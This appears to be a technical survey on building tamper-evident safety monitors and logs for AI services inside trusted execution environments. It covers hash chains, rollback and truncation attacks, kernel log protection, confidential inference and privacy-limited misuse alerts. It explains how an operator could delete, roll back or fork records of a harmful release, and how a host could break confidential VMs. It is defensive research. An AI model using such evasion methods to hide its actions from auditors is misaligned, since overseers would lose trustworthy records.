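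Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them.

### The hash chain

KNOX, the regulatory sandbox by Duddu and colleagues, links its records in a hash chain:

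*c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)*, starting from *c_0 = H(∅)*

Here *m_i* is the hash of the record's contents, *seq_i* is its sequence number, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The starting value *c_0* is the hash of an empty input. Each chain value is computed from the previous one, so the last value depends on every record in the log.

Suppose a gate has made four decisions, and the second was a mistake that the operator would like to hide.

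| Entry | What it records | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless response released | *c_1 = H(c_0 ‖ 1 ‖ m_1)* |
| 2 | Harmful response released | *c_2 = H(c_1 ‖ 2 ‖ m_2)* |
| 3 | Harmful response blocked | *c_3 = H(c_2 ‖ 3 ‖ m_3)* |
| 4 | Harmless response released | *c_4 = H(c_3 ‖ 4 ‖ m_4)* |

An auditor already holds *c_4*. If the operator changes "released" to "blocked" in entry 2, *m_2* changes, and so do *c_2*, *c_3* and *c_4*. If the operator deletes entry 2, the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3. The operator can renumber the later entries to close the gap, but the final value still differs from the auditor's *c_4*.

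Deleting entry 4, however, leaves entries 1 to 3, which form a valid chain ending in *c_3*. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like one that never had more entries. An auditor who holds *c_4* will notice the missing entry, but one who gets both the log and its final value from the operator won't.

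Such an auditor also can't detect a complete rewrite, because the formula contains no secret and the operator can invent four harmless entries and compute a new chain for them. The log therefore needs a signature, and someone outside the operator's control has to hold a recent chain value.

### One attestation for many signatures

The TEE's hardware can sign the log, but asking it to attest every record separately is slow. KNOX instead signs records as it signs its judge's verdicts, with a key made inside the TEE that one hardware attestation vouches for. At about 4 milliseconds per attestation and 0.1 milliseconds per signature, the two methods take, for 1,000 records,

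*1,000 × 4 ms = 4 seconds*

*4 ms + 1,000 × 0.1 ms ≈ 0.1 seconds*

Someone who rewrites the log outside the TEE doesn't have the private key and can't sign the new version.

KNOX keeps a separate log, called an attested execution graph, for each run of an agent. Every proposed tool call has an entry showing the expected and actual calls. Checks, results, blocked actions and stops have their own entries. When several agents share the work, the log splits into branches. The hash chain fixes the contents and order of the entries, and a second hash fixes the branching, so nobody can later move an action to another agent's branch. At the end of the run, the hardware signs both hashes and the public key.

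If the recomputed hashes match the signed ones, the verifier accepts the log as complete for that run. It treats a consistent log without a valid hardware attestation as only the beginning of an unfinished run, and any mismatch as tampering.

Because the final attestation is made when a run ends, killing the process before then destroys the run's records and any attestations made so far. An operator who suspects a run has gone badly could kill it and start again. Every chain also begins with the same *c_0*, so the logs an operator hands over don't show that another run took place. A deployed service may run for months, so its gate would need to sign the latest chain value at regular intervals and link each new run to the previous one.

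### Truncation and missing entries

To detect a truncated log, an auditor needs its latest chain value and entry count from an independent source. *BioFirewall* accepts both and recommends publishing the chain value to an append-only store run by a second party. In *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), regular checkpoints authenticate the chain value and entry count together. Entries added since the last checkpoint remain unprotected, so if a gate publishes a checkpoint every minute, someone can still remove up to a minute of records unnoticed.

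A gate could also put the log entry's number and chain value into every response it seals. Clients would then hold these as receipts, and the operator couldn't delete an entry without contradicting its receipt.

Checking a receipt against a plain chain is cumbersome. *Accountability of Things* (2023) explains that proving one record's membership requires the whole chain of hashes leading to it. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value. The proof then needs one hash per level, or about 20 for a million records.

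A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for customers, by running two properly attested copies of the gate. Each audience would see a consistent history. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, faces the same risk. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, uses witness cosigning, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a client accepts it. The operator would then need the witnesses' help to maintain two versions.

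All these methods protect only entries that reached the log, so they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment on an agent harness, the software that runs an agent, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the harness's own log. The log's hash chain revealed none of them because the harness had also written the chain, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

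In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every cryptographic check, but the company's mail gateway has delivered four. Only comparing the two records reveals the fourth email, and the auditor still can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it. An auditor of a safety monitor could similarly compare the gate's log with a record of outgoing responses kept by a separate network team. A response that appears only in the network record may have bypassed the gate.

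### Rollback

A TEE loses its memory when it stops, so the log has to go to storage, which the host usually controls. In a rollback attack, the host crashes the TEE, restores an old copy of its disk and starts it again. *Rollbaccine* (2025) says the restarted program can't detect this attack, because it looks the same as an ordinary crash. Encryption and signatures don't help, since the TEE itself encrypted and signed the old copy.

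In the example with four entries, the host could restore the disk to its state after entry 1. The gate would check the chain, find it valid and record its next decision as a new entry 2. The record of the harmful release would be gone, and the gate would sign the replacement with a genuine key.

A rollback also resets everything else the program has stored. *Rollbaccine* gives the example of a program that allows ten password guesses and keeps the count on disk. The attacker restores the disk after each series of guesses and never reaches the limit. A safety monitor that suspends users after ten blocked requests would have the same weakness.

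The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how a program uses one on Intel's SGX. The program raises the hardware counter and saves the new value with its data as a version number. After a restart, if the saved number is lower than the counter, the data is old.

Confidential VMs have no trusted counter of their own. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that using an SGX counter takes 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wears the counter out within days. Their storage system for confidential VMs instead uses a trusted counter service on another machine. Each log entry contains its own counter value and the previous entry's, and an authentication code protects both. After a restart, the system follows these links through the whole log and compares the newest state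 with the counter service.

Contacting the service for every entry would be slow, so CVM-Store groups entries into epochs and updates the counter once per epoch. In blocking mode, it holds further changes until the service has confirmed the current epoch, so an attacker who crashes the machine can erase at most one epoch. In non-blocking mode, work continues while confirmation is pending, and the attacker can erase up to two epochs. The interval between counter updates ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds.

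The system guarantees that old data never passes as current, but it doesn't guarantee that every entry survives. A gate built on it would have to hold each response until the counter service had confirmed the epoch containing that response's record. Otherwise the host could deliver the response and then roll back the log to remove the record. With long epochs, waiting for confirmation could add more than a quarter of a second to a response. Sommer and colleagues assume the counter service is honest, so an operator who might want to delete records shouldn't run it.

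### Veil's log service

The gate writes its own records in protected memory. An investigator also needs records of the rest of the service, such as which programs started and which connections they opened. Linux produces those records, and an intruder who takes over its kernel can delete them.

Veil, which runs Linux below a small security monitor in the same confidential VM, includes a service that protects these records. Ahmad and colleagues added a hook to Linux's audit system, which logs security-relevant events:

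1. A program asks for an operation that the user has marked as critical.
2. Linux creates the record and sends it to the log service, which runs at a higher privilege level.
3. The service appends the record to memory that Linux can't access.
4. Control returns to Linux, which carries out the operation.

Even if an operation compromises the kernel, its record is already safe. Linux can add records but can't change or remove them. Only the remote user can have records deleted, and only through an authenticated channel after retrieving them.

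An attacker who controls the kernel can still submit false records or stop sending any. Ahmad and colleagues therefore trust only the records made before the takeover, which they think are usually enough to show how the attacker got in. This limit doesn't apply to a gate that creates its records at the higher level.

The team measured five programs that produced between 1,500 and 61,000 records per second. The programs ran 1.4% to 18.7% slower with the log service than without logging, and 0.3% to 8.7% slower with Linux's own audit system, modified to keep its records in memory too. A safety monitor might write one record per response, so the same mechanism would add only a few microseconds to each response.

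### HitchHiker

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier log protection in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*. Their team includes Veil's lead author.

One objection to many designs is that they put the log inside a hypervisor or in TrustZone, an older Arm TEE. Both offer wide interfaces for unrelated functions, such as managing virtual machines, and a bug in any of those functions can expose the log. Veil's security monitor is less open to this criticism because it is small.

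They also object to copying every record into protected memory as soon as it appears, as Veil and OmniLog do. They measured a slowdown of up to 52.6% in OmniLog, not Veil, while it ran the Redis database. Systems that collect records and send them to a separate device avoid this delay, but leave the records exposed for at least 15 milliseconds.

HitchHiker collects log records in a buffer in Linux's memory. Every millisecond, or more often if the administrator chooses, a timer triggers a small monitor in the processor's firmware. The monitor withdraws Linux's access to the buffer, and Linux continues with an empty one. A protected process reads the withdrawn buffer, and the monitor writes the records to a disk that Linux can't reach.

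Withdrawing access to a 64 KB buffer, as HitchHiker does, took about 4,500 processor cycles, while copying it took 401,000. For a single 256-byte record, copying was faster (2,783 cycles, compared with 4,383), so HitchHiker's method saves time only for batches.

| | Five desktop programs | Five server programs |
|---|---|---|
| HitchHiker | 1.8% slower | 9.9% slower |
| OmniLog, rebuilt by the same team | 8% slower | 26% slower |

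These are averages with a one-millisecond timer. The team had to emulate the Arm feature behind the HitchHiker figures because no commercial chip offered it yet. A version that used existing hardware slowed the programs by 2.2% and 9.7%. HitchHiker has about 32,000 lines of trusted code, including 29,000 in Arm's standard firmware. Its results aren't directly comparable with Veil's because the team used a different processor and also logged network traffic and application messages.

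### The gap before protection

To run quickly, HitchHiker allows a short gap between an event and its protected record. Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do in that time. They used DirtyPipe, a known Linux flaw that gives an ordinary user full control, and then loaded a kernel module that erased the unprotected records. The whole attack, which they repeated 50 times, took about 12 milliseconds and produced 1,407 records.

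| Timer interval | Fewest records lost | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 ms | 3 | 16 | 35 |
| 15 ms, as in the earlier design | 7 | 618 | All |

At the two shorter intervals, all the lost records came from the last step, loading the module. The records of the break-in itself survived. An attacker might get more time by tricking the kernel into lowering the timer's priority, which the prototype doesn't yet prevent.

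Losing the last millisecond of records matters little for reconstructing a break-in, but a safety log could lose the one harmful response that an auditor is looking for. A gate that records each response before releasing it prevents this loss, so batching suits only less important events.

HitchHiker is designed to help a company protect its own computers from intruders. It relies on the machine's administrators being trustworthy, so it can't stop a dishonest operator from deleting logs.

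### When storage is full or withheld

Veil's log service keeps its records in a reserved part of memory. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a machine typically produces about 1 GB of logs a day, so a user with 1 GB of reserved memory has to collect them daily. An attacker could fill that space much sooner. At 61,000 records per second, the highest rate in Veil's tests, and 256 bytes per record, the average size in HitchHiker's, it would take about a minute:

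*61,000 × 256 bytes ≈ 15.6 MB per second*

A log that overwrites its oldest entries when full would let an attacker erase evidence by flooding it. HitchHiker avoids this by making new events wait until a buffer is free. A gate that fails closed also makes new events wait, so a flood could interrupt the service. The gate can reduce this risk by storing the full records elsewhere and keeping only the latest chain value and entry number, which take less than 100 bytes, in protected memory.

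Chains and signatures can't force a host to return records it has deleted. HitchHiker's monitor writes all protected records to its disk before a normal shutdown, but it can't if the power fails. Veil keeps its records in the confidential VM's memory, so a host that stops the VM destroys any that the user hasn't yet collected. Sending each record to a second organisation before releasing the response would keep a copy where the host can't delete it, but would add another network delay.

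An auditor with a published checkpoint can prove that entries are missing, but can't tell what they contained. If the checkpoint covers 5,000 entries and the operator produces only 4,000, then 1,000 are missing. Zhao recommends reporting the affected claim as undecidable, naming the missing record, and listing the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. An operator could still benefit from this if the lost records would have proved a violation. A regulator could remove that advantage by treating missing records as a violation in themselves, but that would also punish operators who lost them by accident. Zhao leaves open who should bear this uncertainty.

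## How can a provider detect misuse when it cannot read the traffic?

An auditor who finds a suspicious entry in a safety log will usually want to read the conversation behind it, but confidential inference prevents the provider, the company that operates the AI service, from reading it. The user's software encrypts each prompt for a TEE, which runs the model and encrypts the response before sending it back. This lets hospitals, banks and law firms use a model without showing their files to the provider, but it also hides an attacker's prompts.

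OpenAI began testing such a service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Meta already runs a private AI chat on AMD's confidential VMs and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026).

A provider normally runs classifiers on the traffic, searches its logs for patterns and has staff read what looks serious, all of which require plaintext. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can move into the TEE, but some misuse shows only across many exchanges, so a monitor has to retain information from earlier conversations to catch it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.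 In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### A blueprint without a safety monitor

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to build such a service. It assumes that the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that supplies the computers don't trust one another.

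One way to encrypt a conversation is to have the company that supplies the computers decrypt the prompt and pass it to the trusted execution environment (TEE). That company could still run its own checks, but the model's owner could not. Another way is to let only the TEE decrypt the prompt, in which case every check that reads text has to run there too.

The program in the TEE may use the data only in ways that inference strictly requires. Users should also be able to confirm that the service doesn't save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. Taken literally, these rules exclude a safety log that contains text, and perhaps the classifier as well. A gate that refuses a harmful request and keeps no record of it would fit the rules better than one that reports the user.

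The paper doesn't discuss safety classifiers or misuse by users. The only monitoring it recommends is that the service holding the key to the model's weights log each use of that key. But the design could also support a classifier, because the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader for encrypted weights and could load a classifier's weights too. The paper also warns that an attacker can bring back a retired enclave with a known flaw if the key service still accepts it. A provider that replaces a weak classifier would therefore have to revoke the old version's access to its keys, or the host could keep running it.

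Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service of this kind, Model Vault Encrypted. A proxy on the customer's side checks the attestation before it sends anything, then encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it. On AMD machines, the proxy verifies the processor's evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA to verify the GPU's. On Intel machines, it accepts a signed token from Intel's attestation service.

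Cohere's page doesn't mention abuse detection or safety logs. It states that whatever runs inside the TEE can see the customer's plaintext, and that the code is open source. A customer would have to check that code to find out whether a monitor reads the plaintext and what it sends out.

### Alerts that go to the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system for business customers that leaves the conversations, and most of the investigating, with the customer.

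Both started from zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5, and kept the data for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) says the reason was that sophisticated misuse spreads across sessions and accounts. Requests made with a stolen access key, for instance, look ordinary one at a time. Regulated companies understood the argument but still couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and let outsiders see privileged material.

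In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a similar system.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | On the customer's infrastructure; storage at OpenAI under the customer's keys is in development | In the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys |
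| What analyses them | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of an alert | Monitoring metadata, and a report back from the customer |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" with the harm category, the status and the IDs of flagged transcripts |
| Progress | Rollout began in September 2026 | Public beta began on November 23, 2026 |

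The date of OpenAI's rollout comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention TEEs or attestation. It promises that staff have no copy of the customer's keys and can't see the content, but an automated system must decrypt text on some machine to analyse it. Anthropic's system also makes temporary copies, which Abdullahi says it promptly deletes. Unless attestation covers the machine that does this work, the customer can rely only on the provider's account of what happens there. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible and expects verifying it to be the hard part.

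A TEE could supply the missing evidence, with the same key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for model weights:

1. The customer's key service holds the key to the stored conversations. It releases the key only to a monitor whose attestation shows an approved measurement.
2. The monitor decrypts the recent conversations inside the TEE and scores them together.
3. It encrypts the full alert for the customer and writes it to the customer's storage.
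4. It sends the provider a message with a few fixed fields, such as category and severity.
5. It erases the plaintext and the key.

The fixed fields in the fourth step leave no room for message text, as in the gateway built by Xie and colleagues.

### What may leave the TEE

Every output gives the provider something to act on and also tells it something about the user.

| What leaves | What the provider can do | What the provider learns |
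|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the gate only refuses | Rely on the refusal | Perhaps that a refusal took place |
| A count over many users | Notice a wave of attacks | Little about any one user, if the groups are large |
| Category and severity for one account | Warn or suspend the account | That this account raised a flagged subject |
| IDs of flagged conversations | Point the customer to the evidence | Which conversations, and roughly when |
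| The text, with the user's consent | Investigate fully | Everything in the text |

Even the first row leaks some information. The host can see the size of an encrypted message, and refusals are usually short, so a small message can suggest a refusal. To hide this, the gate would have to pad its refusals to the length of ordinary answers and delay them to match.

A safety log that records the hash of each prompt can also reveal what a user wrote. Someone who suspects that a user sent a particular short message can hash that message and compare the result with the log. If the message is one of a million likely ones, a computer can try them all in about a second. The gate can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing and giving that value only to the user.

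A verdict alone is not enough for child sexual abuse images. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. A TEE that followed the same practice would need a way to release plaintext images, and whoever controls the classifier that flags them would control which images are released.

### How a safety check could become a search

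Even a one-bit flag that shows only whether a conversation broke a rule can reveal what users discuss, because the provider usually writes the rule and can change it. Suppose a new version of the classifier also flags any mention of a certain journalist. Every user's conversations pass through it, so the provider receives a list of the accounts that mentioned her, even though no text has left the TEE and the attestation is still valid.

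Repeated questions can also reconstruct what one person wrote. If the provider can run different rules over the same stored message, *q* yes-or-no answers distinguish up to

*2^q possibilities*

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find one name in a list of a million, if each answer halves the remaining names. More detailed alerts reduce the number needed. With eight categories, four levels of severity and the option of no alert, each answer has 33 possible values, so four are enough (*33^4* is about 1.2 million). These numbers are only an illustration. Systems that look for patterns over time make it easier to ask repeatedly, because they keep conversations available to be read again. Anthropic analyses a rolling window of traffic and, according to Help Net Security, doesn't say how long the window is.

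*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists as a benefit that nobody can obtain users' queries from the provider by subpoena. But if the monitor can report on users, a government could order the provider to add a rule to the monitor instead of asking for stored messages.

Privacy advocates object to confidential AI services on wider grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, holds that AI features must not weaken encrypted messaging, and that AI built into a device should not access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in (EFF). In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, EFF staff members Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem. They contrast these services with end-to-end encryption, which gives mathematical guarantees that the company can't read a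 message, and are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, is blunter. He wrote about Meta's service for the American Civil Liberties Union, and considers the promises of confidential cloud computing shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. An audit of the same service gives some support to this view. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model before launch, all of which Meta has fixed. The auditors warn that any input the measurement doesn't cover can become a vulnerability. A list of forbidden subjects that the monitor loads after start-up would be such an input.

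According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*, the messaging service Signal considers confidential computing insufficient because AI providers would still decide how much privacy users get. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* similarly notes that people treat an assistant as a personal tool although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data. This is the hardest objection for a safety monitor to meet, because better hardware doesn't change who sets the rules.

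### Limiting what a monitor can report

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that safety and privacy have to conflict. It suggests that preventing misuse may not require anyone to collect personal data or monitor chats. Instead, every run of a model would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. This works well for refusals, because they don't have to be reported to anyone. If the provider also wants to suspend accounts or trace an attack, some information has to leave the TEE, and the design has to limit what gets out.

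**Published rules.** If the measurement covers the rules, any change to them changes the measurement, and outsiders can see what changed if the builds are published. They could easily spot a rule that names a journalist in a readable list, but not in the weights of a neural network. If the provider keeps the weights secret so that attackers can't practise on a private copy, users can tell from a hash that the classifier has changed, but not what it now looks for. An auditor could test the new version, though a classifier trained to react to one rare name would probably pass any general test.

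A rate limit on rule changes restricts how much the provider can learn about each message. Suppose the monitor deletes conversations after 30 days, accepts new rules at most once every 30 days, and gives one yes-or-no verdict per message under each set of rules. Each message is then checked against at most two sets of rules, and the two verdicts can distinguish only four possibilities. That is too little to reconstruct a message, but the provider could still run a single search across all users. The provider may also have to wait a month to close a gap that attackers have found. Applying new rules only to new messages would avoid the wait, but the monitor would then miss an attack that began before the update.

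The monitor can report aggregate counts, such as 40 conversations about biological weapons flagged today, without identifying the customers. The provider learns that an attack is under way and can strengthen its filters, but it can't tell which accounts to suspend. The monitor could itself refuse further requests from an account after several flags, provided it is protected against rollback. Counts can still expose individuals. If the total is 41 for all customers and 40 for all but one, the remaining customer was flagged. The monitor should therefore report only on large, fixed groups and add a little random noise to each count.

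Counts would prevent the search for people who mentioned the journalist, while rate limits would not. When the classifier is secret, counts therefore protect users better than the other two measures. They suit consumer services, where users deal directly with the provider. For business customers, a signal about the account seems easier to justify, because the customer can see the same alert and dispute it.

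### False alarms and appeals

When misuse is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. The probe-based system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a bank that sends a million requests a day would have 500 flagged. If ten of the million were real attacks and the classifier caught them all, 490 of the 500 flags would be mistakes. The 0.05% rate applies to single requests. OpenAI's announcement gives no rate for alerts about patterns, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had disclosed little about how it handles false positives.

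Under both companies' systems, the customer's security team separates real misuse from false alarms. Its members already have permission to read the material and know the business, so they may recognise a legitimate penetration test that an outsider would mistake for an attack. However, this gives the team more work, and Gogia remarks that zero data retention moves the forensic burden to the customer without removing it.

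The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials. If the customer or someone on its security team is misusing the model, the people who hold the evidence have a strong incentive to call the alert false. OpenAI can still act on the alert's category and severity, but it would be suspending a customer without seeing what the customer did.

A customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant conversation with OpenAI. The provider has no copy to compare it with, but a safety log could show whether the text is genuine. The customer hands over the conversation with the random value that the gate added before hashing, and the provider recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed log entry for that verdict. A match proves that the classifier judged this text. The customer may still have withheld other conversations, so a reviewer should ask for all the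 conversations the alert refers to.

A user could also appeal without disclosing the text to anyone, if a larger or newer classifier classified it again inside the TEE and returned only the result. However, the second classifier may make the same mistakes as the first, and the user would still get no explanation from a person. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work on such guardrails, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges.

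Missed attacks are harder to find than false alarms because nobody appeals when the monitor approves a request. A provider that can read traffic can sample conversations that its classifier passed and look for harmful ones. Without that access, a provider can send known attacks through test accounts and count how many the monitor catches, but this only measures performance on attacks the provider has already thought of.

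Consumers have no security team to receive an alert, so in a private chat service for individuals, the full alert would go to the person suspected of misuse. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

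## How is the trusted code kept small?

To know what a private AI service's monitor can report about them, customers have to read the code inside the TEE or trust someone who has. A reviewer can work through a few thousand lines, but not everything in a confidential VM with a full operating system. Anderson's panel rejected GCOS III as a reference monitor for the same reason. Larger code also needs fixing more often, and clients have to approve a new measurement after every fix to a measured kernel.

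### What to count

A compiled Linux kernel contains only a fraction of the source code's 31 million lines, because the source includes drivers and options that most machines don't need. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) counted only the lines compiled into each kernel. It also measured the finished binary and the input points, the places in the code where a running kernel reads a value supplied by the host. A malicious host can choose these values to make the kernel misbehave.

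| Kernel | Lines compiled in | Binary | Input points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.19 as shipped with Ubuntu 22.04 | 2,048,000 | 68 MB | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19 prepared for Intel TDX | 2,046,000 | 56 MB | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1 configured for Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 27 MB | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 1.2 MB | 177 |

Lines and input points measure different risks. Preparing Linux for TDX removed 93% of the input points and almost none of the code.

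A single input point can be enough to compromise a confidential VM. In the Heckler attack, the host injects interrupt 0x80, an old way for programs to make system calls. Linux handles the interrupt as if it came from a program and executes a system call, which can lead to the host taking full control of the VM. Linux's developers have fixed this flaw, but Kuvaiskii and colleagues expect similar attacks on the hundreds of other inputs.

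The input counts are estimates from a static analyser, which searches source code without running it and can flag harmless points and miss dangerous ones. The counts also don't cover the code that handles users' messages. A gate decrypts connections and parses prompts and responses, and anyone with an account can send it malformed text.

### Trimming or replacing the kernel

The least disruptive method is to switch off parts of Linux. The kernel configuration for Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, has 789 features, compared with 2,836 in the kernel prepared for TDX. The Firecracker kernel has about half as many lines but only 17% fewer input points. It still has more than a million lines, too many to review.

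A library operating system replaces the kernel and gives a single application only the operating-system functions it needs. Gramine-TDX, developed largely at Intel, runs unmodified Linux programs this way in a TDX confidential VM. It has one simple scheduler, three small device drivers and no support for older 16-bit or 32-bit programs. About 40,000 of its 57,000 lines come from an existing library operating system, Gramine. Its developers estimate that only 5,000 of the new lines could be vulnerable to the host and need special review.

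Much of the reduction in trusted code comes from leaving storage and networking to the host. Gramine-TDX contains no file system or network stack. Its drivers pass requests such as "read this file" to the host, which carries them out. Gramine-TDX encrypts files the developer marks as sensitive, but the application has to encrypt its own network traffic.

Any reply from the host could be an attack, so Gramine-TDX copies each control value into its own memory before checking it. The host then can't change the value after the check. Gramine-TDX also checks pointers and lengths, and stops if the host departs from the expected protocol. A configuration file, the manifest, lists the files that the application may open and the hashes of those that must not change. The attestation includes a hash of the manifest, so a client who approves the manifest also approves the program and its libraries.

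Gramine-TDX doesn't prevent rollback between one run and the next, so a log writer would still need a trusted counter or outside checkpoints.

The simple drivers are slow. Files were copied at 5% to 6% of normal speed, and the Memcached database handled about 5% as many requests as it did without protection. Redis lost 35% to 61% of its throughput, partly because a helper program on the host forwards the traffic. Programs that mainly compute slowed down much less. AI software on the processor was less than 10% slower on average, although a compressed Llama model was up to 87% slower when it used many threads. A gate handles only a few kilobytes per response and spends most of its time waiting for the classifier, so it could probably tolerate slow drivers, but the operator would have to test this at peak load.

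Gramine-TDX also supports only one process and no GPU. The gate and the log writer would have to share that process, and a large classifier would have to run in a second TEE and sign its verdicts.

A safety monitor benefits from boundaries between the programs inside its enclave, because an intruder confined to the classifier can falsify verdicts but cannot steal the sealing key or rewrite old records. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) suggests instead that little security is lost when programs share a process. A Nitro enclave runs ordinary Linux and could separate its programs, but Trail of Bits considers this pointless because an attacker inside any one of them already undermines the enclave's isolation and attestation. That is a sensible assumption when planning for a break-in, though it doesn't remove the benefit of limiting what the intruder can reach.

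### Moving the trust below Linux

An operator who needs Linux can keep it in the confidential VM and trust only a small layer at a higher privilege level. In Veil, the security monitor and three protected services total about 4,100 lines of code, and Ahmad and colleagues changed fewer than 1,200 lines in Linux and the hypervisor. They consider this small enough for rigorous testing. A gate and a classifier would add to the total.

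The choice of language affects how many mistakes a given amount of code contains. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could read or write the wrong memory, a common source of security flaws. Low-level programs sometimes have to bypass these checks to control the hardware, and Rust confines such code to blocks marked "unsafe", so the number of unsafe blocks is another measure of what a reviewer has to trust. AMD's SVSM, which runs at the highest privilege level, has 150 unsafe blocks, and its successor, COCONUT, has 235. The new part of Gramine-TDX is written in C, which has no comparable protection.

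Rust doesn't prevent errors of logic. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSMo*, describe a serious one in AMD's SVSM:

1. Linux asks the SVSM to share one of Linux's own memory pages with the host, and the SVSM agrees.
2. The host changes its memory tables so that the page's address now leads to the physical memory that holds the SVSM's secret key.
3. Linux asks to have the page back as private memory. The SVSM accepts the page and gives Linux access to it, and Linux can read the key.

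The attack requires an intruder in Linux and a malicious host to work together. The SVSM can prevent it simply by erasing the page before handing it over. AMD fixed the flaw after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. In a safety monitor, the same mistake could expose the sealing key.

### Proving the code correct

Zhou and colleagues found the flaw while proving that VeriSMo, their replacement for the SVSM, was secure. Formal verification shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The programmer states what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards, and a tool checks that the second always follows from the first. The paper gives the example of a function that should return a random key but always returns 123, which the Rust compiler accepts but a verifier rejects.

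VeriSMo is difficult to verify because the host can interrupt it at any moment and rearrange the memory it is using. Zhou and colleagues split the proof into two layers. The upper layer describes AMD's hardware as an abstract machine on which the host and Linux may do anything the hardware permits. This layer shows that VeriSMo's memory stays safe as long as VeriSMo follows certain rules. The lower layer shows that the Rust code follows those rules, even when it runs on several processors at once. They checked both layers with Verus, a verification tool for Rust.

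One of the theorems concerns a private memory address *a* that VeriSMo reads before and after an attack. If both reads succeed, then

*read(Ψ, a) = read(Ψ′, a)*

where *Ψ* is the state of the machine before the attack and *Ψ′* is any state that the attackers can bring about. The host can make the second read fail, which halts VeriSMo, but it can't supply altered data. A second theorem shows that anyone else who manages to read a secret gets only its encrypted form. The team also proved that VeriSMo's own code never uses a secret to choose its next step or a memory address. This rules out some of the timing differences that side channels exploit.

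VeriSMo has about 8,800 lines of executable code, including the library modules it uses, and only 32 unsafe blocks. The specifications and proofs total about 20,000 lines, and a 32-core machine checks them in about six minutes. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many months of work the proofs took. They found almost no slowdown in a standard benchmark of Linux running above VeriSMo. A round trip between Linux and VeriSMo took 0.012 milliseconds.

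The proof still depends on the Rust compiler, Verus, the description of AMD's hardware and about 260 lines of trusted code, none of which the team verified. VeriSMo also uses a cryptographic library that others had verified.

VeriSMo's theorems concern isolation and don't cover safety checks. A proof about a gate would need to show that it seals a response only if the classifier approved that exact text and the log confirmed the record. The same kind of tool could probably verify this property, because it is a precise statement about a few thousand lines of code. Nobody has a precise specification of "harmful", so the proof would have to take the classifier's verdict as given.

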